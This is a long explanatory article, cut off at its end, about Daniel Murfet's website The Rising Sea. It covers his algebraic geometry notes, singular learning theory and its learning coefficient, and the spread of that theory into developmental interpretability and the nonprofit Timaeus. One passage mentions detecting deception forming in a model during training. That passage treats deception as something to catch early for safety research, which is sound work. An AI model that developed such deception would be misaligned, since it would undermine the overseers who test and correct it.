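# The Rising Sea, Daniel Murfet's website, and how singular learning theory reached AI alignment

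## What the site holds, and its years as a mathematics archive (2003 to 2018)

The Rising Sea is the personal website of Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked at the University of Melbourne until early 2025. It is mostly an archive. The largest part is lecture notes on algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that polynomial equations define, and on category theory, a general language for mathematical structures and the maps between them. The rest is talks, seminar programmes, student theses and teaching material, nearly all from 2015 to 2022.

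Researchers in AI alignment come across the site because of singular learning theory (SLT), the statistician Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which different parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can give the same behaviour. *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, introduces it as a theory broad enough to cover deep neural networks. On the forum LessWrong, where much alignment research first appears, the topic page *Singular Learning Theory* includes four Melbourne master's theses from 2021 and 2022 in its reading list. The Rising Sea's news list announces all four, and the site hosts at least one of them. Readers who follow the theory's introductory literature therefore soon reach Murfet's site, though most of its pages are about other subjects.

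A neural network is a function made of many simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers, which turns an input such as a sentence into an output such as a guess at the next word. Its parameters are the numbers those operations use, often billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the data. Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters a little at a time, usually by gradient descent. This method repeatedly computes the slope of the loss $L$ at the current parameters $w$ and takes a small step downhill, $w \to w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. People can't simply read off from the trained parameters why the network behaves as it does, and interpretability is the research that tries to work this out. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, including in situations that never came up in training.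 *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents SLT as a way to relate training data to the structures inside a model, with uses in both interpretability and alignment.

### The title

Murfet (2016) explains on the welcome page that the title comes from a passage by Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry on new foundations in the 1950s and 1960s. Murfet found the passage in an article by the philosopher Colin McLarty. A longer extract from Grothendieck's memoir *Récoltes et semailles* appears on nLab, a collaborative mathematics wiki. In it, Grothendieck compares a hard problem to a nut that one can soak in water for weeks or months, until the shell is soft enough to open by hand. He also compares it to a stretch of hard ground by the shore. The sea comes in so slowly that "nothing seems to happen, nothing moves", but in the end the water surrounds the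 ground that resisted.

As advice about method, this means that a mathematician should leave the problem alone for a while and develop the general theory around it until the answer follows with little effort. Jean-Pierre Serre, one of Grothendieck's closest correspondents, gave much the same description in a 1986 letter, reproduced in *The Generalist* (The Big Questions, 2014). He wrote that Grothendieck's approach "envelops and dissolves" a problem "in a rising tide of general theories". Serre was asking whether Grothendieck had largely given up mathematics for some deeper reason than weariness at carrying so many thousands of pages. Someone who works this way has little to show for most of the time and cannot easily tell whether the theory will ever solve the problem.

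Ravi Vakil's textbook on algebraic geometry is also called *The Rising Sea*. It is a separate work.

### The site in 2026

On 10 May 2026 the front page was one long column, with a welcome, news and talks, a note on mass surveillance, the lecture notes, a plan for a reading group in logic and a list of references on computation. Murfet evidently kept editing old entries in place, so the dates above them are not a reliable indication of when the text was written. The welcome is dated 3 January 2016 but mentions seminars at metauni, a network of virtual rooms on the gaming platform Roblox and the chat service Discord, which the site joined around the start of 2021. The news entry is dated December 2015 but runs to October 2022.

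The Rising Sea's news list has 23 items, eleven of which announce master's theses. The latest items are two theses from October 2022. The front page does not mention alignment or developmental interpretability, the research programme that studies a network's internal structure by following how it forms during training. It still places Murfet at Melbourne. According to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, Murfet moved in early 2025 to Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies SLT to alignment. The newest available copy of the welcome page, from 20 June 2026, has the same text. By May 2024, nLab already described the site as an inactive blog.

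For Murfet's present work, then, the site is the wrong place to look. It is a good record of what Murfet was doing before.

### Notes from the doctorate

Murfet wrote the lecture notes as a doctoral student of Amnon Neeman at the Australian National University and put them online "in the hope that they may be useful". The Rising Sea's *Lecture Notes* (2015) lists 55 typed sets: 25 on algebraic geometry, ten on commutative algebra and 20 on category theory and noncommutative algebra. There are also handwritten notes on the early sections of Robin Hartshorne's standard textbook. The oldest dated item is a 2003 translation, made with Tamah Murfet, of the introduction to the first volume of *Éléments de géométrie algébrique* (EGA), Grothendieck's treatise on the foundations of algebraic geometry.

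The sets of notes build on one another. Most have an acronym, which proofs in other sets use to cite their numbered results. For example, "(MRS, Proposition 6)" refers to Proposition 6 of "Modules over a Ringed Space". A note on foundations (FCT) gives the logical background for all the others. Murfet warns that some acronyms may refer to notes that never went online.

One strand shows how the sets build on each other. "Abelian Categories" (AC) introduces the basic concepts. "Derived Functors" (DF) uses them to construct cohomology, which measures, among other things, how far solutions on small regions of a space fail to fit together into one solution on the whole space. "Derived Categories" (DTC and DTC2) then works with sequences of objects, called complexes, and treats two complexes as the same when a map between them preserves all their cohomology. Two further sets apply this to geometry.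 "Derived Categories Of Sheaves" (DCOS) deals with sheaves, which assign data to each region of a space so that matching local pieces glue together. "Derived Categories Of Quasi-coherent Sheaves" (DCOQS) narrows this to the sheaves that come from algebra, and includes Neeman's version of Grothendieck duality, a theorem about how such sheaves behave under maps between spaces. A student could start with the definition of a category and work up to the supervisor's own research.

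Murfet does not claim that the notes are original. He says most of the results come "from one book or another" and lists the main books. He describes the notes on ringed spaces as "quite rough in places" and those on formal schemes as unfinished. The notes on the Zariski site are probably straight from EGA, though he does not recall. The notes are detailed and include steps that textbooks leave to the reader.

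Other mathematicians seem to have used them that way. nLab calls the notes "nice and reliable", and some research papers cite them for background. *Quasi-coherent torsion sheaves, the semiderived category, and the semitensor product* (2021) refers to the October 2006 notes on derived categories of quasi-coherent sheaves. *Aspects of Condensed Mathematics* (2025) lists four sets from the same year, on abelian categories, derived functors and derived categories. The notes were still being cited nearly two decades after Murfet wrote them as a doctoral student, even though published textbooks cover the same material.

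Two papers also cite Murfet's 2007 doctoral thesis, *The Mock Homotopy Category of Projectives and Grothendieck Duality*, at its address on the site: *Locally torsion-free quasi-coherent sheaves* (2012) and *On flat generators and Matlis duality for quasicoherent sheaves* (2019). These citations are weaker evidence that people read the site itself, because Murfet never put the thesis on the preprint server that holds his other papers, so anyone who wanted it had to get it from the site. A handful of references can't measure the size of the audience, but they do show that it consisted of people working on sheaves and derived categories, over more than a decade.

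Murfet later added material for undergraduates to The Rising Sea. *MAST30026* (2018) is the page for a Melbourne course on metric and Hilbert spaces that he taught from 2018 to 2021. It has complete notes, problem sheets, recordings and a Discord server open to anyone studying the material.

### Singularities, proofs and programs

The talks list covers October 2015 to July 2022 and has 38 entries, besides a short lecture course in Korea. Matrix factorisations are among its commonest subjects and appear in seven titles. A matrix factorisation of a polynomial $f$ is a pair of square matrices $A$ and $B$, with polynomial entries, whose product in either order is $f$ times the identity matrix. The polynomial $x^2+y^2$ has no factors over the real numbers, but it does have a matrix factorisation:

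$$\begin{pmatrix} x & y \\ -y & x \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x & -y \\ y & x \end{pmatrix} = (x^2+y^2)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Geometers care about these pairs because they give information about singularities, the points where the shape $f=0$ stops being smooth, such as where it crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. Where the shape is smooth, the factorisations are trivial. Murfet had therefore worked on singularities for years before he encountered singular learning theory, which depends on them.

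The site's other main subject is logic. The Rising Sea's *References on computation* (2015) traces Murfet's interest in the theory of computation to the logician Jean-Yves Girard and to linear logic, which Girard invented. In ordinary logic, a proof can use an assumption any number of times, but in linear logic, using an assumption consumes it unless a special mark makes it reusable. A proof in linear logic therefore shows exactly what is copied and what is discarded. This matters for computing because, under the Curry-Howard correspondence, a proof is a program and simplifying the proof is running the program.

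The Rising Sea's *Reading group on proof-nets* (2015) outlines two meetings of the Melbourne logic seminar in April 2016. A proof-net is a proof drawn as a graph, which leaves out the arbitrary order in which someone wrote down the steps. The first meeting covered cut-elimination, the procedure for simplifying proofs, and two theorems: one identifies which graphs come from proofs, and the other shows that cut-elimination always ends. The second meeting covered how long cut-elimination takes. Patrick Baillot and Damiano Mazza had shown that limiting how a proof reuses its assumptions also limits the running time. Under tight enough limits, cut-elimination finishes in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical computation.

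The Rising Sea's seminar archive shows that the group studied neighbouring subjects: the Curry-Howard correspondence and topological field theory in 2016, topos theory (a branch of category theory with close ties to logic) in 2018, and quantum computing in early 2019. The 2018 seminar received funding from Data61, an Australian government research body, and other sources for a project on tools "to aid human reasoning about mathematics and software".

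### First signs of an interest in AI

The front page presents machine learning as a danger only once, in connection with surveillance. After Edward Snowden's leaks, Murfet wrote an essay on surveillance with Nils Carqueville, a frequent collaborator. The note that links to it, The Rising Sea's *Mass Surveillance* (2015), calls mass surveillance a threat to the free inquiry that mathematics needs. It adds that the technology on both sides is mathematical, with machine learning helping to make surveillance possible and encryption helping to protect people from it. The note is concerned with how people use the technology and does not raise the worry behind alignment, that a machine might fail to do what its makers intend.

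Murfet's scientific interest in AI first appears in "Linear logic and deep learning", a talk given with Huiyi Hu at a logic meeting in Melbourne in June 2016. "Algebra and Artificial Intelligence" followed in May 2018, "Mathematics of AlphaGo" in November 2019, and an introduction to deep learning theory in January 2021. Only these four titles out of 38 name AI or one of its methods. Murfet's University of Melbourne staff profile, *Dr Daniel MURFET*, lists logic, algebraic geometry and topological field theories as interests, but not deep learning. This suggests that AI was a sideline, though one clearly connected to the logic.

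The connection is plainest in *Derivatives of Turing machines in Linear Logic*, a preprint of May 2018 that dealt with an obstacle to finding programs by gradient descent (Clift and Murfet, 2018). A Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, follows a table of rules that can't be changed slightly, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Clift and Murfet encoded the machines as proofs in linear logic, for which other logicians had already defined a derivative, and gave each possible symbol a probability. The derivative then gives the rate at which the probabilities of the output change as those of the input change. This makes it possible to start from an uncertain table and improve it step by step against examples, much as one trains a neural network.

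The undergraduate course included some reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial from rewards, though students did not have to know it for the 2021 exam. One lecture proves Banach's fixed point theorem: if a map on a complete metric space shrinks all distances by at least some fixed factor below one, it leaves exactly one point unmoved, and applying the map repeatedly from any starting point leads to that point. The same lecture covers the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The discount provides the shrinking factor, so the equation has exactly one solution and repeated updating leads to it.

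In the second half of 2019 the Melbourne seminar spent a semester on deep learning and reinforcement learning, with the aim of understanding AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human players of Go. Its running theme was the difference between small and large problems. For a small game, a computer can store a value for every position. Go has far too many positions for that, so the program needs a network that estimates the value of new ones. The organisers considered AlphaGo's success at this the scientifically interesting part. Murfet lectured on reinforcement learning and AlphaGo, Thomas Quella on the statistical mechanics of an early kind of neural network, and Susan Wei on deep learning as a continuous dynamical system. Mingming Gong was scheduled to speak on networks for images. A year later all four helped write the preprint that brought Watanabe's theory to the site.

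## Watanabe's theory enters the site (2018 to 2022)

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), by Murfet, Wei and colleagues, came out of Murfet's reading of Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009). In the 2024 interview with AXRP, he said that he had followed deep learning since about 2012 without working on it. AlphaGo and a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues persuaded him that it held something for a mathematician to explain. Hestness and colleagues had found that a network's error falls along a regular power law as its training data grow. Murfet opened Watanabe's book while looking for a way into the field with the tools he already had. It seemed almost designed to attract an algebraic geometer, and he took it for "some kind of crazy theory" and put it away, but later came back to it. Hardly anyone worked on the subject then apart from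 Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p(y\mid x,w)$, one for each setting of the parameters $w$. Bayesian learning starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, which gives each parameter a weight before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that the parameter gave to the data. The result is the posterior:

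$$p(w\mid D_n)\;\propto\;\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}, \qquad L_n(w) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

Here $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ samples and $L_n$ is the loss. As $n$ grows, the weight moves towards parameters with low loss.

Much of classical statistics assumes that the model is regular, meaning that different parameters give different distributions and that any small change to the parameters changes the distribution at a nonzero rate (the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). The loss near the best parameter is then shaped like a bowl, and the posterior concentrates around that parameter as data accumulates, becoming approximately Gaussian. A model that fails either condition is singular.

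Neural networks fail both. A common building block, the ReLU unit, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. This symmetry holds all over parameter space, and in the interview Murfet called it boring. He was interested in degeneracy that varies across that space, because different kinds of solution then have different amounts of it.

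A toy network with two parameters, $f(x)=abx$, shows how singularities arise. If the true function is zero, the loss above its minimum is proportional to $a^2b^2$, so every point with $a=0$ or $b=0$ is a perfect solution. At most of these points, only one parameter can change without increasing the loss. At the origin, either parameter can change, but changing both at once increases the loss. The perfect solutions form a cross, and the crossing point is a singularity in the geometric sense.

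### The learning coefficient

Write $K(w)$ for the loss above its minimum and look at the parameters near a solution for which $K(w)<t$. As $t$ shrinks, so does the volume of this set, roughly like $t^\lambda$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, or the local learning coefficient (LLC) when one wants to stress that it belongs to a particular point. A low value means that a comparatively large share of the nearby parameters do almost as well. Formally, $-\lambda$ is the largest pole of the function $\zeta(z)=\int K(w)^z\varphi(w)\,dw$. In simple cases the volume is enough:

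| $K$ near the solution | Where $K<t$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+\dots+w_{10}^2$ | a ball in ten dimensions, radius $\sqrt t$ | 5 |
| $w_1^2+\dots+w_8^2$, two parameters free | a ball in eight dimensions, with two free directions | 4 |
| $w^2$ | an interval of length $2t^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | an interval of length $2t^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| $a^2+b^2$ | a disc of area $\pi t$ | 1 |
| $a^2b^2$ | a thin cross, area about $2\sqrt t\,\log(1/t)$ | 1/2 |

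In the first two rows, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters that matter. A regular model with $d$ parameters always has $\lambda=d/2$. The other rows show that counting parameters isn't enough to find $\lambda$ in general. Both $w^2$ and $w^4$ depend on one parameter, but $w^4$ has a flatter bottom and half the $\lambda$. The product $a^2b^2$ depends on both its parameters, but its $\lambda$ is half that of the sum.

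For a realistic $K$, nobody can read off $\lambda$ this way. Watanabe's method relies on a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, which guarantees coordinates in which $K$ looks locally like a product of powers, such as $a^2b^2$. The integral is easy in these coordinates, but finding them is hard, and Murfet recalled that the field used to need about one doctoral student per model. Nobody knew whether $\lambda$ could be estimated in a large network, and he was pessimistic.

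### The free energy formula

The coefficient matters because it helps determine which solutions get the posterior's weight. The free energy of a region $\mathcal W$ of parameters is the negative logarithm of its total weight, and Watanabe proved that for large $n$

$$F_n(\mathcal W) = -\log\int_{\mathcal W} e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss at the best point of the region. A rough argument shows where the second term comes from. Take out the factor $e^{-nL}$. What remains in the integral is $e^{-nK(w)}$, which is close to one where $K$ is well below $1/n$ and close to zero where $K$ is well above it. The region that counts therefore has volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$ is $nL+\lambda\log n$.

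A region with low free energy has a large share of the posterior. The inaccuracy term in the free energy grows in proportion to $n$, while the complexity term grows only in proportion to $\log n$. The posterior can therefore concentrate on a crude, degenerate solution when data are scarce and shift to a more accurate, more complex one as $n$ grows, a change called a phase transition.

Suppose region A has $\lambda=4$ and a loss 0.01 higher than that of region B, which has $\lambda=5$. The difference in free energy is

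$$F_A-F_B \approx 0.01\,n-\log n.$$

At $n=100$ this is about $-3.6$, so A has about 37 times the weight of B. The two have equal weight near $n=647$. At $n=800$ B has nearly four times the weight of A, and at $n=2{,}000$ about 240,000 times. The solutions themselves don't change, so the move from A to B comes entirely from the extra data.

The example leaves out the full expansion's $\log\log n$ term, which distinguishes the crossing point of $a^2b^2$ from the rest of the cross, and its constants, which depend partly on the prior. If the prior gave A seven times the weight of B, the switch would come near $n=870$ instead. The loss gap on an actual dataset also fluctuates around its average, and a real model has many more than two regions. Murfet acknowledged in the interview that the unknown terms could in principle prevent the predicted transitions from showing up in real systems. The formula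 also describes the limit as $n$ goes to infinity, and *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) notes that even a huge training set is far from infinite for a deep network.

The largest gap is that people train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Gradient descent follows one path through parameter space, and no theorem shows that the path ends where the posterior is concentrated.

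### "Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good"

In the 2020 preprint, Murfet and colleagues invited deep learning researchers to take up the theory. They start from the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models, which gives a model with $d$ parameters a complexity penalty of $\frac d2\log n$. By this criterion one should almost never choose a deep network, because $d$ is enormous. But the derivation assumes a regular model. The correct penalty is $\lambda\log n$, and for a network $\lambda$ may be far below $d/2$. On this view, networks work partly because they are degenerate, which explains the preprint's title.

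The coefficient also determines how well a model predicts new data. A full Bayesian prediction averages over all parameters, weighted by the posterior, and its expected error above the minimum is about $\lambda/n$. Predicting from the single most probable parameter also gives an error proportional to $1/n$, but the constant is generally larger than $\lambda$ unless the model is regular, in which case it equals $\lambda$.

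One set of experiments tested this on tiny networks, with three inputs, three outputs and five units in each early hidden layer. A full Bayesian average was infeasible, so Murfet and colleagues fixed the early layers and averaged over only the last one or two, sampling from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). For the network with one early hidden layer and a ReLU in its final block, the error was about $3.1/n$ with sampling over the last two layers and $5.3/n$ with the single best parameter. They also tried the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as Gaussian, but it did so badly that they left it off the main plots. This is consistent with the theory for the last two layers together, where the model is singular. But they had expected the approximation to be sound for the last layer alone, and it still gave errors hundreds of times larger.

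In a further experiment, Murfet and colleagues tested whether simpler true functions have lower coefficients. The model had five hidden units and 21 parameters, and the true functions used three, four or five units. The estimates of $\lambda$ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. They rise as predicted, but each step is only about half the usual spread between repeated estimates, so the support is weak. All three are far below the 10.5 of a regular model, and the five-unit estimate is far below the 8 given by a simple count of free directions. Murfet and colleagues concluded that the loss near the solutions is nothing like a bowl. The sampler may instead have explored too little of the posterior, and they had no exact value to check against.

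They acknowledged that no method existed for estimating $\lambda$ in a modern network, and that the basic theorems assume some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, which is unrealistic for language or images. They also noted that, strictly speaking, $\lambda$ is not defined for ReLU networks because the ReLU function has a corner, although a smooth substitute gave almost the same numbers.

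### Programs as singular points

The other preprint announced on The Rising Sea in October 2020, *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021), connected Watanabe's theory to Murfet's work in logic. Murfet's 2018 papers with James Clift had defined a derivative for Turing machines, and the preprint used that construction to treat the search for a program as a problem in Bayesian statistics.

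They start with a universal Turing machine, which reads another machine's code from a tape and simulates that machine. As in the 2018 work, each entry of the code is a set of probabilities, and the universal machine draws a new sample each time it looks up an entry. Ordinary programs are isolated points in a continuous space of noisy ones. Each noisy program has a loss on a given set of example inputs and outputs, and every program that gets all the answers right is a singular point of the loss function.

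Clift and colleagues proved that $\lambda$ is at most $\frac12(M+N)\,c$, where $M$ and $N$ are the numbers of states and symbols available, and $c$ is the smallest product of states and symbols that any correct machine uses. A problem that a small machine can solve therefore has a low upper bound on $\lambda$. The theorem doesn't determine $\lambda$ itself, which also depends on how the program uses each state and symbol.

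Their main test problem was to accept a string if it contains an A. The space of noisy programs has 30 dimensions, so a regular model would have $\lambda=15$. Because a 14-dimensional family of programs solves the problem perfectly, $\lambda$ is at most 8. MCMC estimates of $\lambda$ ranged from 8.1 for strings of up to seven letters down to 3.2 for strings of up to ten, with standard deviations between 1 and 3.5. Clift and colleagues offered these only as rough figures consistent with the theory. They also suggested that programs are so hard to find by gradient descent because a wrong but very degenerate program can have lower free energy than any correct one, and the search may get stuck there.

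The bound relates $\lambda$ to program length, but $\lambda$ also depends on how the program handles errors, as Murfet and Troiani (2025) show in *Programs as Singularities*. Suppose the universal machine has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of misreading one entry of the code each time it reads it. If one misreading can spoil the answer, the chance of a wrong answer is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. The loss in their set-up behaves like the square of that chance, so it grows like $\varepsilon^2$, and this direction contributes $\lambda=1/2$. If the program recovers from any single misreading and only two together can spoil the answer, the chance is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ and the loss to $\varepsilon^4$. This is the $w^4$ case in the table, so the direction contributes $\lambda=1/4$, even though the program uses the entry just as much as before.

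More generally, if a program corrects up to $C$ errors among $d$ allowed kinds, then $\lambda\le d/(2(C+1))$ in the model where only those errors occur. A program that does a calculation three times and takes a majority vote is longer than one that does it once, yet it may have the lower coefficient. It may not, because the extra code adds directions of its own and the voting step can also go wrong. Murfet and Troiani claim the bound only for a restricted set of errors because, if every kind is allowed, no later step can repair an error in the last step of the run.

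They worked through one program for the string problem by hand, running it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Of the 30 possible single changes to the code, 24 have no effect on the loss to second order. Two combinations of the other six also have no second-order effect, which leaves four directions in which the loss curves upwards. One of the four corresponds to the instruction that keeps the machine in its accepting state once it has seen an A, which is essential on these inputs. The geometry does seem to identify the parts of the program that matter, at least in this small case.

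Two programs can therefore give identical answers but have different coefficients, and the posterior will eventually favour the one with the lower coefficient. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism, meaning that the evidence bears on how a model computes its predictions as well as on the predictions themselves. The idea is attractive for interpretability because it suggests that one could learn about a network's internal workings by measuring the loss at nearby parameter values.

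They raise a serious objection to their own work, which is that the geometry depends on the choice of universal machine. One could build a machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result in a table, which would remove that part's structure from the loss. They answer that structure belongs to the execution of a program and not to its text alone. This seems right, but it means that $\lambda$ is not a property of the program by itself. The problem is less pressing for a neural network, which comes with its own way of being executed. It still isn't known whether gradient descent favours error correction as the posterior does.

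### The theses and the seminar

Four of the master's theses on the site took up these subjects. Among them, Tom Waring's (October 2021) continued the work on programs, and Murfet and Troiani build on it. Spencer Wong's (May 2022) covered the algebraic geometry of two-layer networks, and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts's (October 2022) covered structural degeneracy in networks.

Liam Carroll's thesis, also from October 2021, studied phase transitions. Carroll writes in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* that the thesis showed both first- and second-order transitions in small ReLU networks as the true function was varied, using MCMC samples to see where the posterior was concentrated.

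In the first experiment, both the true network and the model had two hidden units. Carroll rotated the weights of the true units towards each other through an angle $\theta$, until at $\theta=\pi/2\approx1.57$ they lined up and a single unit could compute the same function as both. The model could then represent the function exactly in two ways, either by using both units or by using one and leaving the other dead. The smallest network that computes the function needs nine parameters before the units line up and five afterwards. The samples switched to the solution with a dead unit at about $\theta=1.26$, when that solution was still slightly inaccurate. This is a first-order transition, with the same trade of accuracy for simplicity as in the example with regions A and B, except that the truth changes and $n$ stays fixed. Carroll's prior also favoured small weights, which may have contributed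 to the switch.

The second experiment used three units whose weights cancel out, so that reversing all three gives the same function up to a constant. Carroll lengthened one of the true weights, which made the reversed arrangement less and less accurate. That arrangement had never held most of the samples, and it held none once the weight reached about twice its original length. Carroll classed this as second-order, because a solution vanished while the bulk of the posterior stayed where it was.

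The networks are very small, and the experiments sample directly from the posterior, so they don't test how gradient descent behaves. They do show that the predicted transitions can happen at finite sample sizes, which does not follow from the formula alone.

The theses reached readers outside Melbourne largely through metauni, which hosted a seminar on SLT. The reading list on LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* page comes from that seminar. Besides the theses, it contains Watanabe's two textbooks (the "gray book" of 2009 and the more statistical "green book" of 2018), the 2020 preprint and Edmund Lau's blog, *Probably Singular*.

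Several of the students kept working on the subject. Will Troiani, whose 2019 master's thesis is also on the site, went on to write about programs with Murfet. Lau, as Murfet's doctoral student, worked with Wei on estimating the learning coefficient in real networks. Carroll rewrote his own thesis for LessWrong as *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, with a grant from the Long Term Future Fund. He later joined Farrugia-Roberts, Murfet and others in studying how language models develop during training.

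## The theory reaches alignment research (2022 to 2024)

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who worked on alignment, emailed Murfet to ask what SLT could contribute to it. Murfet didn't answer the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet replied that he didn't think the theory was useful for alignment. He told AXRP in 2024 that the alignment research that made immediate sense to him as a mathematician, such as the work of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, had seemed far from statistics. He had also doubted that the theory's Bayesian results carried over to gradient descent.

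Murfet changed his mind for two reasons. First, he had read the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the difficulty of controlling machines, and thought the problem serious but not pressing, because AI didn't work. He had since come to believe that AI would work, but didn't connect the two beliefs until Gietelink Oldenziel's question. Second, he did mathematics to add his "little brick" to a shared human understanding that might otherwise come decades later, and this seemed much less worthwhile if a machine would soon do the same work in seconds for five cents of electricity. He talked it over with several people, especially his former student Farrugia-Roberts, and by mid-2023 he had a rough idea of how SLT might help people study the way structure forms in a network.

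### How the theory spread

Jesse Hoogland wrote *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023) as a trainee in the programme now called MATS. The post, an enthusiastic introduction to SLT for LessWrong readers, credited Carroll's thesis and the metauni seminars. Carroll then published his own LessWrong sequence, timed for a summit on SLT and alignment in Berkeley in June 2023. Watanabe gave the keynote, and the organisers recorded more than 20 hours of lectures. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, attended after hearing several people mention the theory. He recalled that at some point in 2023 everyone around him seemed to be talking about it.

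The theory was brought to alignment researchers through seminars, forum posts and a week of lectures. The Rising Sea had only a small part in this, since its news list stops before the posts and the summit. It did announce the theses, so someone who followed up Hoogland's reference to Carroll could well have ended up there. The site may also have helped Gietelink Oldenziel find Murfet, who didn't tell AXRP how that happened.

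### Developmental interpretability

The summit's organisers soon published a research plan, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, 2023). It proposed studying networks roughly as developmental biologists study animals, learning how a body works partly by watching it form from an embryo. Mechanistic interpretability, the established approach, usually looks in a finished network for features (the things it represents) and circuits (the groups of weights that compute with them). The four wanted to follow the network through training and work out what each phase transition added.

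They gave three reasons for focusing on phase transitions. Researchers had already seen sudden changes during training. Such changes should be easy to spot, because some measurable quantity changes sharply. And they might be similar from one network to the next. A science of networks would need that kind of regularity, just as the science of mice depends on different mice having the same organs in the same arrangement.

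Murfet's background in logic shows in the proposal. Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, a program can serve as a record of the steps that built it. In the long run, Hoogland and colleagues hoped to read the sequence of phase transitions in a similar way, as a record of how training built the network's "program". Their nearer goal was to detect when a network's structure changes, find which weights are involved, and tell people who test models when and where to look. In the best case, developers could stop a training run as deception or another dangerous trait began to form.

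The plan depended on the conjecture that most of the sudden changes people see in training are phase transitions in SLT's sense. This isn't obvious, because phase transitions in physics happen to large collections of particles, and a training run is more like the path of one particle. The proposal's answer was that the shape of the loss governs both the path and the posterior, so the two should be related even if nobody yet knew how.

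It also listed four ways the plan could fail. Few important structures might form in transitions, or transitions might be too frequent to sort through. Each transition might involve most of the network, so researchers would again have to interpret the whole thing. Or the structures might be too isolated from one another for researchers to combine them into an understanding of the final model. The plan set aside the first six months for checking the basic ideas on known examples.

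Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel launched Timaeus in October 2023 to carry out the plan. The research agenda came from Murfet, who stayed at Melbourne. They started with a $142,000 grant, and their main funders included Evan Hubinger, Hoogland's former mentor at MATS. Besides doing research, they wanted to bring established mathematicians and scientists into alignment. By its first progress report, in early 2024, Timaeus had a team of six and had given talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the report, Timaeus also promised to judge the basic science by what it contributed to alignment.

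The founders recognised that a better theory of deep learning might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. Murfet thought the risk depended on what was limiting progress on each. He reasoned that publishing theory would add little danger if AI could become dangerous without deep new theory, but that the trade-off would need to be reconsidered if progress stalled until someone found a theoretical insight. He admitted he had no systematic way to decide.

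### Estimating the local learning coefficient

None of this could start without a way to measure $\lambda$ in a real network. Lau and Wei decided to try stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a cheap method of approximate sampling that works much like ordinary training with added noise. It starts at a trained parameter $w^*$ and repeats the step

$$w \;\to\; w-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L(w)+\gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi .$$

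Here $\varepsilon$ is the step size, $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and a small random batch of data supplies the gradient. The gradient pulls the parameter downhill, the noise pushes it about, and the term with $\gamma$ keeps it near $w^*$. The factor $\beta$, usually $1/\log n$, weakens the pull of the data so that the sampler can explore. The estimate is the average rise in loss along the way, suitably scaled:

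$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\Big).$$

With $n=10{,}000$, for example, the scale factor is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.05 gives $\hat\lambda\approx 54$.

The scaling follows from the volume law $t^\lambda$ that defines $\lambda$. The sampler weights a parameter with excess loss $t$ by $e^{-n\beta t}$, so the excess losses of its samples have a density proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta t}$. The mean of that distribution is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. In a degenerate region, the noise often moves the parameter in directions that don't change the loss, so the average rise in loss is small.

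If $\gamma$ is too small, the sampler may drift to a different solution, and if it is too large, the sampler moves too little to capture the shape of the loss landscape. The definition also assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, but the weights of a half-trained network are not at one. The sampler may then find lower losses than at its starting point, and the estimate can be negative, though a true $\lambda$ never is.

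Checking the estimates is hard because mathematicians know the true $\lambda$ for so few models. The best check came from deep linear networks, which just multiply matrices, and whose exact values Miki Aoyagi had worked out. Lau and Zach Furman found that SGLD gave fairly accurate estimates for these networks at up to 100 million parameters. This surprised Murfet, who considered it an open problem why the method works even there. Deep linear networks are also less degenerate than ordinary ones in important ways. Murfet thought the estimated values for language models were probably wrong in absolute terms, but he had more confidence in how they changed during training.

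### A toy model with polygons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the theory on a network small enough to analyse by hand. Researchers at Anthropic had designed it in 2022 to study how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. It compresses six numbers into two and then tries to recover the six:

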